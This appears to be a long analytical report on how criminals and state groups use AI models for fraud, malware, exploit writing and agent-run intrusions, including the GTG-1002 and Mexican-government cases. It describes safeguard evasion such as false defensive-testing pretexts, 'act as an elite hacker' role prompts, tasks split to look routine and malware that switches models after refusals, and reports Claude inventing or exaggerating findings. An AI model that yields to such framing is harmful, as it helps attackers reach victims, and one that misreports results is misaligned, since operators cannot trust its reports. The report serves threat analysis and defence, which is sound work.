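Microsoft's researchers argue that AI lets attackers produce convincing messages and identities at "unprecedented speed and volume", which makes complex attacks easier. The UK government's AI Security Institute was more cautious about one part of this, the help a criminal can get by asking a model. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft.

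With advice from police and policy officials, the researchers wrote a series of 12 requests for each crime, covering it from planning to expansion. One version stated the criminal purpose, and another asked for the same information under an innocent pretext. Another model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 6, one for "actionability" (whether a criminal could use the answer directly) and one for "information access" (whether it offered more than a web search). A 1 meant a refusal or no answer, and a 2 meant only generic information or what a basic search would find.

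Most of the answers scored low, with 88.5% rated 1 or 2 on actionability and 67.5% rated 1 or 2 on information access. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more on actionability, meaning the material was ready to use. That share was 22.5% for two open-weight models that other developers had altered to remove their safety training. An innocent pretext raised the average scores on the two measures by 0.86 and 1.20 points. Of the three crimes, the models helped most with impersonating a chief executive.

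These percentages describe individual answers, but a criminal does not need most answers to be good, because he can repeat a request or switch to a more helpful model. The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else the researchers varied. They tried only simple ways of getting round safety rules and did not adapt their requests to the replies. They relied on experts' judgement to compare the answers with a web search, and did not test people who had only a search engine. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

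The test also covered only text, not the cloned voices and altered video in the Hong Kong and Singapore cases. It did not measure time saved or whether anyone would fall for the result. A model that teaches a fraudster little may still do hours of routine work for him, so the test's findings are compatible with the phishing experiment, in which skilled researchers built a tool around the models and measured clicks.

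### What official loss figures count

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its annual report for 2025, which lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. "AI related" is an additional label, not a type of crime, so the same losses also appear under headings such as investment fraud, and adding the two would count them twice. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

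AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses and cost their victims about $118,000 on average with or without AI, so the higher average does not mean that AI doubled the losses.

The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI use only if they notice it, and they may not recognize a good voice clone or a fluent AI-written email. Some may also blame AI when the impersonator was a skilled human. The figures also do not separate cases in which AI was essential from those in which it only improved a profile picture.

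Other figures do not separate fraud that used AI from fraud that did not. Mai and colleagues cite British police data that put total losses from romance fraud at £106 million a year, with or without AI. Microsoft says it stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud in the year to April 2025, "many likely aided by AI content". A graphic on the same page omits "likely" and describes the schemes as "many AI-enabled". Microsoft gives no number for the AI cases in either place.

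## Malware written by models and malware that queries them

Reports use "AI malware" to mean two things. Some of it was written by a person with a model's help and runs without any AI. The rest sends requests to a model while it runs, as PromptLock did. A model provider may be able to disrupt the second kind after it has reached a victim, but not the first.

### What a model adds to ordinary malware

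Much of the help from Gemini that Google described in February 2026 was ordinary programming support. APT41, a Chinese state group, used Gemini to fix errors as it worked and to translate code. It also gave Gemini the manuals of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples. UNC795, another Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week throughout its attacks. Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules, but a request to fix a faulty script often doesn't break them. Google believes this help speeds attackers up but does not measure by how much.

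A model can also help a group stop depending on other people's tools. According to Google, the Iranian group that revealed its control server to Gemini had previously used public tools and was researching how to write its own malware. Security products already recognise many public tools, so even unremarkable new code can be an advantage.

CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM show a third use of models, to disguise malware. Google links both programs to suspected Russian hackers who attack Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of code that plays no part in the attack, which makes the harmful lines a smaller share of the file and gives scanners and analysts more harmless-looking material to get through. LONGSTREAM's filler is coherent code for routine administrative tasks, such as its 32 daylight saving checks. Google infers from CANFAIL's comments about unused blocks that the attackers asked a model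 for large amounts of inert code and that the model labelled it.

The evidence that a model wrote the malware is stronger for CANFAIL than for LONGSTREAM. CANFAIL's decoy code is labeled, and a person trying to hide code has no reason to add labels that help defenders skip the decoys. LONGSTREAM repeats the same harmless query 32 times, but conventional software can also pad a program with junk and repeated queries, so the repetition alone would not show that a model wrote it.

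Sometimes the code contains the name of an AI tool. COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange, has a component named after Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions. The kit also loads images from Lovable's servers. Google counts the kit's wordy log messages as another sign of AI use, though a person could have written them.

### How closely models can copy real malware

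*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* measured how well small models reproduce existing attacks. Attackers like PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, because it can control much of the computer. The researchers collected 817 real malicious scripts and 1,127 one-line commands, each with a description in plain English. They trained four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on most of these pairs, then had the models write code from the remaining descriptions.

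The researchers ran each generated script and its original on separate virtual machines and recorded which of 198 detection rules each one triggered. The rules, which come from a public collection, look for suspicious behaviour in a computer's logs. If G is the set of rules that the generated script triggers and T the set that the original triggers, the overlap between them (the Jaccard index) is

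J = |G ∩ T| / |G ∪ T|

J is the number of rules that both scripts trigger, divided by the number that at least one of them triggers. If the original triggers five rules and the copy triggers four of those and no others, J is 80%. The best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a median J of 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts triggered exactly the same rules as the originals. For the other three models, that share was between 31% and 47%.

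Both figures measure how closely the copies resemble the originals, not how often they would be detected. The researchers had switched off the computer's protections to simulate an attacker who could already run programs on it. A close resemblance is fairly good news for defenders, since a copy that behaves like the original triggers the same rules. The comparison covers only the 212 of 236 originals (90%) that triggered at least one rule, so the median of 84.5% implies that at least half of the DeepSeek model's copies triggered a rule too. The wording of the generated code often differed from the original, however, so a scanner that looks for known text would probably miss some copies that behavioural rules catch.

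The task was also easier than inventing malware. The scripts had at most about 250 lines, and the descriptions set out step by step what each script had to do. Judging by how the researchers drew their sample, nearly half of the test items were one-line commands. In preliminary tests, models without the special training were not accurate enough to write working PowerShell malware. But the three models the study names date from 2024, and newer models of the same size would probably do better.

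### How malware queries a model

Malware that queries a model can work in a cycle. The program collects information about its surroundings, such as the buttons on a phone's screen, and sends it to the model with a written request. The model returns code or instructions, and the program carries them out. It can then send a description of the new situation and repeat the process. The program usually sends its requests over the internet to a provider's API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the model. Each request includes a key, which works like a password and identifies the account.

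Of the four examples in the table, only PROMPTSPY sends the model a description of its surroundings. The other three use requests that their developers wrote in advance.

| Malware | Found by | What it requests from the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google, June 2025 | New versions of its own code that antivirus software will not recognise | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | CERT-UA and Google, 2025 | Windows commands that gather system details and documents | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
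| HONESTCUE | Google, September 2025 | Code that downloads and starts further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | ESET; Google later found more functions | The next tap or swipe on an Android phone | Works as a backdoor; Google does not say whether it had victims |

PROMPTFLUX was the most ambitious of the four. One version included instructions for Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour, keeping the access key and the rewriting instructions in each new copy. If this worked, a file fingerprint would be out of date within an hour. But Google found that the developer had disabled the function that would update the program. Each rewrite could also introduce an error that broke the program. If each had a 95% chance of working (an invented figure), the program would have only a 29% chance of still working after 24 rewrites.

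PROMPTSTEAL was Google's first example of malware that queried a model in a live operation. It posed as an image generator and led the user through making pictures. In the background, it requested commands from a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, and ran them without checking them. The tasks were routine, and the developers could have written the commands themselves. The main advantage of using a model was that a scanner would not find the commands in the file.

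HONESTCUE works in a similar way. It compiles the code it receives and runs it in memory, so this stage leaves no file on the disk. Its request describes a program that downloads and runs a file, which legitimate installers also do, so little in the request would lead Gemini to refuse. Google noticed that one VirusTotal user had uploaded many slightly different samples, which suggests that one developer or a small group was testing which versions antivirus products would detect.

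PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to choose where to tap on a phone's screen. This is hard to script in advance because phones differ in their screens and menus, so a fixed list of places to tap would fail on many of them. The malware sends Gemini a list of what is visible on the screen, and Gemini returns a gesture and its coordinates. ESET discovered one use of this method, keeping the malicious app pinned in the list of recent apps. Google concluded that the developers had designed it for a wider range of tasks. Some of the malware's other tricks need no AI, such as an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button that blocks the victim's taps.

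### Where the design breaks

Each call to a hosted model needs an internet connection and a working key. A company can block AI services on computers that don't need them, or investigate when a program that should not use AI contacts such a service. A provider that learns of the malware can look up the key and close the account. Google disabled the assets behind both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY.

Attackers have tried to get round this. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, and PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key without reinstalling it. PROMPTFLUX always requested the latest stable version of its Gemini model, so that retiring an old version would not stop it. But a new version may answer differently or refuse, and the developer could not test it first.

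The prompts and provider addresses also give defenders something to search for. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a free toolkit for this from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence arm. (An attack framework in Google's November report has the same name, but the Talos toolkit only looks for malware.) CAIRN has up to 24 filters that search information about suspicious files, including text extracted from them, for prompts, the addresses of model providers and the typical beginnings of access keys. It can do this without downloading or running the files. Many legitimate programs contain the same addresses, so CAIRN sorts its finds into three levels: signs of AI, signs of AI combined with suspicious behaviour, and matches with a known malware family.

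Fetterman writes that attackers "inevitably" leave such traces. That is probably too strong, because a developer can keep the prompt out of the file. PROMPTSPY already adds part of its prompt separately, and a program can receive the entire prompt from the attacker's server while running.

### New programs in autumn 2026

Talos published three cases in September and October 2026. Each uses a model for a different job, and all three call hosted models.

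*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that queries up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to decide what to do next. Each model chooses an action from a limited set, and the malware carries out the one with the most votes. It looks for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and needs neither a human operator nor a control server. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), it can continue if one of the services fails, so no single provider could stop it.

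Talos has not confirmed any use of CLOSEDQUORUM against victims. The public version contained placeholders instead of working keys, so the researchers inferred the decision process from the code and never saw it run from beginning to end. Traces in the program linked its developer to posts about payment card fraud on criminal forums. The limited set of actions probably makes the program more reliable, but the models can choose only steps the developer thought of beforehand.

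With NIK C2, a human operator writes a request, and the program on the victim's computer forwards it to OpenAI and sends back the answer. This lets the operator have a model analyse stolen data while still connected to the victim. Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, argues that this removes a delay in which defenders could have detected the attack. The gain may be small, since an operator could copy the data and give it to a chatbot on another computer. Talos found a server running NIK C2 on the internet and judged with moderate confidence that NIK C2 was more than a proof of concept. The active server shows that someone had set the system up, but not that it had victims.

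*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, an infostealer, which is a program that collects passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. VOLTA queries a model only after the theft. It first compiles a file on the victim, which can include a home address, an employer and receipts from the victim's email. The model then ranks what the victim owns by how easily a criminal could turn it into money, and assesses how careful the victim is about security. Without the model, a criminal with thousands of stolen files would have to do this work by hand or skip it.

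VOLTA first queries a Claude model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. If the answer contains a typical refusal phrase, the program tries Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and then Gemini. Fetterman takes this as a sign that the developer expected refusals. Even if every provider blocked VOLTA, the criminals would keep the passwords and lose only the ranking.

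### Running the model on the victim's computer

A model on the victim's machine would need no API key or outside connection, and no provider could cut it off. But it would be hard to hide. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, more than 200 times the size of CLOSEDQUORUM, which is 16.4 megabytes. Such a model would also run slowly on many office computers.

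Compressing a model also reduces the quality of its output. The PowerShell study tested compressed versions of its four models to represent an attacker who puts the model inside the malware. The DeepSeek model's share of exact matches fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. Yi, another Chinese model, fell only from 41.3% to 40.2%, which made it the best of the four on this measure, but the share of its output that was valid PowerShell fell from 85% to 69%. All of these tests ran on data-centre hardware, so they do not show how well the models would work on a victim's laptop.

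Local models also leave traces, and one of the filters Fetterman describes looks for the names of common programs for running them. An attacker could instead put an open-weight model on a rented server. No model provider could then close the account, but the malware would have to contact the server, which defenders could block like any other control server. Malware may also use AI tools already installed on the victim's machine. The credential stealer QUIETVAULT, for example, uses AI command-line tools there to search for secrets. This will become more useful to attackers as more people install such tools.

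### Adaptive malware or a fragile novelty

In November 2025 Google called malware that queries models "a significant step toward more autonomous and adaptive malware". NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* went further, treating the findings as confirmation that attackers were building programs like PromptLock, NYU's own prototype, to operate autonomously and evade security systems. Later cases give this reading some support, because they show developers working on the weak points. PROMPTFLUX depended on one model and a key fixed in its code, but PROMPTSPY's key can be replaced, and CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA can use several models.

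There is much less evidence from actual attacks. PROMPTSTEAL is still the best-documented case of use against real targets, and it neither rewrote itself nor chose its own aims. Three months after its November report, Google wrote that it had not seen experimental techniques of this kind cause "revolutionary paradigm shifts". Talos is cautious about what its samples prove. In the description of the Beers with Talos podcast episode *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, it notes that establishing whether putting AI in malware works takes more investigation.

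Ordinary defences still apply. An infostealer that uses model-written code still has to read the browser's saved passwords and send them somewhere, and security products can watch for both. The PowerShell results support this for familiar attacks, though a tenth of the real samples triggered none of the rules. On present evidence, calling a model adds little to most of these programs, except for jobs that are hard to script, such as finding a button on an unfamiliar screen or judging what a stolen file is worth.

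Attackers who want malware that adapts can more simply run an agent on their own server and have it send ordinary commands to the victim's computer. This keeps the key and the prompts off that computer. By November 2026, Google was reporting that attackers increasingly used frameworks in which several agents work together.

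## Finding and exploiting software flaws with AI

Attackers can get malware onto a victim's computer by exploiting a flaw in software the victim already runs. This was the most common method in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, accounting for 32% of the cases where the firm could establish how the intruder got in.

### From flaw to attack

Someone discovers a flaw, someone writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), the software's maker releases a fix, and users install it, though not always in this order. A zero-day is a flaw with no fix yet, so every user is exposed. Once the fix is out, security firms call the flaw an n-day, and only users who have not installed the fix are at risk.

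Models can speed up the first two steps for both attackers and defenders. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws and a tool called CodeMender to repair them. Models probably help less with the last step, because each organisation has to test the update and find a time to restart its systems. In an invented example, a company takes 14 days to install a fix and attackers need 10 days after its release to write an exploit, so the company is exposed for 4 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the exposure rises to 13 days.

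Two flaws in PaperCut's print management software show how quickly the second step can happen. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), attackers were already using both as zero-days in late August. Within a day of the public disclosure, the security firm Huntress and other researchers had used models to build working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring firm GreyNoise tracked a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. In one break-in, the intruder gained administrator control of the whole network within minutes. The researchers know which tools they used themselves, but it is an inference that the campaign's exploits also came from models.

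### Mistakes in a program's logic

Programmers have long used automated tools to look for flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of unexpected input and checks for crashes. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, for example to find places where outside input reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. Both work well on flaws that follow a known pattern or make the program fail.

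A mistake in the program's logic may do neither. Suppose a program requires a second proof of identity at login unless a request is labeled as internal, and anyone can add the label. The program never crashes and runs exactly as written. To notice the mistake, a reader has to realize that the developer meant the second check to protect every account, and that the exception defeats it. Google argues that the most capable models are good at this because they can infer a developer's intention from the code, though they still struggle with the complicated access rules in large companies' software. A skilled person can find the same mistake, but a model can read far more code for the same money.

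### The zero-day of May 2026

The exploit that Google announced in May relied on a mistake of this kind. Google had found prominent criminal groups planning a mass attack together. One of their exploits was a Python script for a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web browser. The script bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. This worked because the tool's developer had hard-coded an exception that trusted something it should not have.

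The criminals still needed a valid username and password for each system. The exploit would therefore have been most useful to someone with a stock of stolen passwords that the second check had made unusable. Google did not name the criminals or the tool, so outsiders cannot easily verify its reasoning. It reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which has released a fix.

Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The Next Web and DIGIT both dropped the "may" and reported that Google had prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals had also made implementation errors that probably interfered with the exploit's use. None of these accounts describes a victim.

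Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped discover the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It points to the script's many teaching-style comments, detailed help menus and textbook formatting. The script also gave the flaw a made-up score on CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale of severity. Google does not believe the model was Gemini and has not identified which one it was, so it has not been able to support the claim with a provider's logs.

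These signs in the script make it likely that a model wrote it, although how likely depends on how common AI-written scripts are, as the earlier calculation showed. They provide very little evidence about who found the flaw, since a model can also write the exploit for a flaw that a person found.

Google's published argument that a model found the flaw is that models are good at finding such logic errors and conventional scanners are not. This makes it less likely that the criminals used a scanner, but a person could still have found the flaw. Programmers and criminals found logic errors by hand long before models could read code, and nobody has published figures on how often criminals now use each method. A model could plausibly have found this flaw, but the evidence for that is considerably weaker than the evidence that a model wrote the script. Google may have other, unpublished evidence.

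John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". His guess is reasonable, since a more careful attacker would delete the comments, but nobody has counted these cases.

### Research by state-linked groups

Google's evidence about state-linked groups concerns their research more than their attacks. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse flaws from CVE, the public list of known flaws, and to check whether sample exploits for them worked. Google concluded that the group was building a larger collection of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. Because the flaws were already public, this work would mostly help APT45 attack organisations that are slow to install fixes. Google does not link the prompts to a particular attack.

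UNC2814, a group that Google associates with China, used Gemini to look for new flaws in the software in TP-Link routers and in programs that use a file transfer protocol called OFTP. It told Gemini to act as a security expert, which is a common way of trying to get round a model's safety rules. In the router software, the group wanted a flaw that would let it run its own code on a device without logging in.

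Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The add-on contains information from more than 85,000 real flaws reported to the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. These examples make a model more likely to detect logic errors that it would otherwise miss. Some attackers also ran agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which Google takes as a sign that they wanted to make their exploits more reliable before using them. Google does not report that the attackers found and used a new flaw in any of these cases.

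### Zero-days and fresh patches

According to CyberInsider, Google said in September 2026 that it had not seen attackers run a system that both finds zero-days and exploits them against real targets without human help. In November it announced exploit_agent. Riley writes that the November report changed Google's September position, but whether it did depends on how one reads the September statement.

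exploit_agent watches popular web applications for new patches. When one appears, it compares the code before and after, works out what the patch repaired, writes an exploit for the old version and runs it. It therefore starts from flaws that the maker has already fixed. If the September statement meant automated attacks in general, exploit_agent is the first exception. If it meant only zero-days, the statement still holds, because Google has not reported that exploit_agent found any.

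Google's evidence came from a server that the attackers had left open to the internet. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a Russian comment in the settings file described the access keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the system may still have been in testing. The server held both data stolen from victims and separate scripts for guessing passwords, so the stolen data alone does not show how many break-ins exploit_agent carried out.

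Attackers have good reason to start with patches, because a patch may change only a few lines, whereas finding a zero-day may require searching the whole program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the year's rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

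Google's other figures fit its explanation less well. Otto reports that Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. If the 11 applies to each month from January to July, there were about 99 by the end of August, or 12 a month. Total exploited flaws rose from about 11 a month to 18. If both counts cover the same flaws, zero-days account for more than half of the increase. The averages are rounded and one unusual month, August, has a large effect, but zero-days clearly rose too.

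Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports from the same analysis that half of the flaws found with AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network. Such flaws are among the most useful to attackers. The share may partly reflect what people ask models to look for, since researchers have good reason to search for the worst flaws first.

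### How the time to exploit became negative

The best-known measure of how quickly flaws are exploited is the average time to exploit, counted in days from the release of a fix to the first known attack. It is negative when the attack comes before the fix. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 days for 2025.

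For example, suppose attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its fix, a second 1 day before and a third 10 days after. The average is

(−30 − 1 + 10) / 3 = −7 days.

Without the 30-day case, the average would be +4.5 days. Mandiant interprets the −7-day average as meaning that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true, but the average alone does not prove it. If attackers exploited nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before, the average would also be −7.

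The figure also does not isolate the effect of AI. The average has fallen by 70 days since 2018, but 64 days of that fall had occurred by 2024. An attacker who builds an exploit from a patch, as exploit_agent does, cannot attack before the patch exists, so this method can bring the average down towards zero but never below it, however fast the model is. Only zero-days can make the average negative. For a zero-day, the number of days depends on when attackers found the flaw, how long the maker took to release a fix and how far back investigators could trace the attacks. Better investigation alone could therefore make the average more negative.

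The flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the April fix, and six more used it afterwards. Mandiant does not mention AI when describing these attacks, and it wrote that 2025 was not the year when "breaches were the direct result of AI". Google Cloud forecast that AI would speed up the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits in 2026.

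### The PHP flaws and the NCSC's warnings

The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two flaws that security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

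Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Models had helped experts find two critical flaws, yet most people who tried to have a model write an exploit evidently failed. The emergency fixes and the restrictions on access probably also helped limit attacks, and five days is a short time to judge.

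The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a similar gap for much of the autumn. In September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, its experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Google's count of 141 exploited flaws does not necessarily contradict this, because it counts distinct flaws rather than attacks, and criminals can exploit more flaws without attacking more victims.

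Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of these attacks used frameworks such as ARTEX, which mostly look for old flaws. The rise therefore came from attackers using known weaknesses more quickly and cheaply, and the NCSC did not report that criminals had begun to find many new flaws themselves.

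NCSC published its next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on 1 December, after a test by the AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the institute's hardest range, a practice network for hacking. The institute had not planted a flaw in it, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. This is much better evidence that models can discover flaws than the comments in the May script, because the testers knew what the models had done. It does not show that criminals have used models in this way, or that they could get the same help from a model whose provider watches for misuse.

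The NCSC advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Fast patching would stop most exploits that attackers build from patches, but it cannot stop zero-day exploits, which target flaws that have no patch yet. Connecting fewer systems helps against both.

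## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

An exploit may get an attacker into only one computer. The rest of a break-in used to need a person to interpret the result of each command and type the next one. An agent can now do much of this work.

### How an agent works through a break-in

A person usually starts by naming a target. The scaffolding then divides the job into small tasks, often by having one copy of the model coordinate several others. To carry out a task, the model requests a tool, such as a scanner that lists the services running on a computer. The scaffolding runs the tool and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. If the scan shows a database, the model might try a default password. If the login fails, it can read the error message and try something else. The scaffolding also keeps notes between sessions, because a model can take in only a limited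 amount of text at a time.

Publishers call very different attacks "autonomous". To compare them, it helps to ask who chose the target, who carried out the steps and who approved the theft or damage. The published cases fall roughly into these degrees:

| Degree | Chooses the target | Carries out the steps | Approves the theft or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Person | Person | Person |
| Directed agent | Person | Model, a few commands per instruction | Person |
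| Supervised agent | Person | Model, for hours at a time | Person |
| Unattended agent | Person | Model | Nobody |
| Fully autonomous agent | Model | Model | Nobody |

One attack can involve several degrees, for example if an agent scans unattended and a person then directs the theft.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins.

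Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to be employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their framework also split the attack into tasks that looked like routine technical requests. It connected Claude to ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. The group focused its own programming on connecting these tools and used little custom malware.

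After an operator gave it a target, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. Once inside, it collected passwords, tested where they worked and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. It kept notes throughout so that another operator could take over. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it, allow the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines, and decide which data to take and keep.

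Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. It bases this on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not publish the calculation. In one of the report's two timed examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database theft and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People account for between about 1% and 14% of the time here, so the 10–20% of the work attributed to them probably includes more than approvals. "Tactical" work excludes choosing the targets and building the framework.

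Claude did 80–90% of the work, but some of that effort was wasted because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It gave the operators passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so they had to check what it reported. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. GTG-1002 fits the description of a supervised agent, since Claude worked alone for long periods but people made the main decisions.

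### The dispute over GTG-1002

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed the case because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Without them, other firms could not search their own records for the same attackers. Only Anthropic's monitoring of its own service had detected the activity. Anthropic's report also names no victims and does not explain how the company identified the group as Chinese or state-sponsored.

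Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this account, because describing Claude as able to do the work of a team of hackers advertises the model. In its report, Anthropic argues that the abilities the attackers misused make Claude crucial for defence, and it advises security teams to start using AI.

These objections have reasonable replies. A provider's logs are the best evidence that an attacker used AI, and nobody else has logs of what Claude did. Anthropic says it informed the authorities and the affected organisations, so people outside the company could have contradicted it. The group's reliance on common tools may explain why there were few distinctive files to publish, although the group's servers must still have had IP addresses. Anthropic also disclosed facts that reflect badly on Claude, including how easily a false identity deceived it and how often it made up results.

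Anthropic published more details in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), its analysis of 832 banned accounts. The analysis reports that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security testing tools. Claude exploited a flaw in a victim's public web server that let it pass commands into the internal cloud network. It then collected access keys from the cloud services there and used them to reach other systems, adapting its approach when it met unfamiliar infrastructure. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, along with documents about how the victim's systems fitted together.

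According to Guru and colleagues, a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine. This differs slightly from the November report's database example, in which Claude downloaded the results itself before a person approved what to take. The accounts may concern different victims or different stages of copying. In either case, a person made the final decision about what the group took.

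The June details make the account more specific and more plausible, since defenders would recognise the path through the cloud. But they also come from Anthropic, and none gives other firms anything to search for. Someone very probably did use Claude in this way, because Anthropic could observe that directly. The claims about the Chinese state and the success of the break-ins deserve less confidence, since they depend on evidence Anthropic has not published.

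### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Other investigators did obtain a record of a similar attack a few months later. In February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, described a breach of Mexican government systems, and it published a technical report on 10 April. The attack ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and reached nine agencies. Check Point Research reports that the investigators recovered the record from servers the attacker controlled. The record contains 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI carried out, in 34 sessions.

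These figures show the division of work better than Anthropic's percentage does. On average, each prompt led to about five commands, and each session contained 32 prompts. The model did most of the typing, but a person kept giving it new instructions, so it was a directed agent for much of the attack. It may still have worked alone for long stretches, which an average would not show.

The attacker asked Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in government networks, write scripts to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reports that the attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that the two models helped with everything from reconnaissance to analysing the stolen data.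 The attacker did some of the work by hand, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026).

Even with this record, some basic facts remain uncertain. Most accounts describe a single attacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Chat logs do not necessarily show how many people were typing. Gambit counts 195 million stolen identities and tax records, but Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure cannot be a count of living citizens.

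Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of Palo Alto Networks, discusses Gambit's findings together with a report by another firm, CloudSEK, on activity in June 2026. Unit 42 says the attackers used several models to troubleshoot problems during their campaigns. That is a smaller role than many headlines about the Mexican breach suggested, but the thousands of executed commands show that the models did more than give advice.

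### Google's six-hour credential theft

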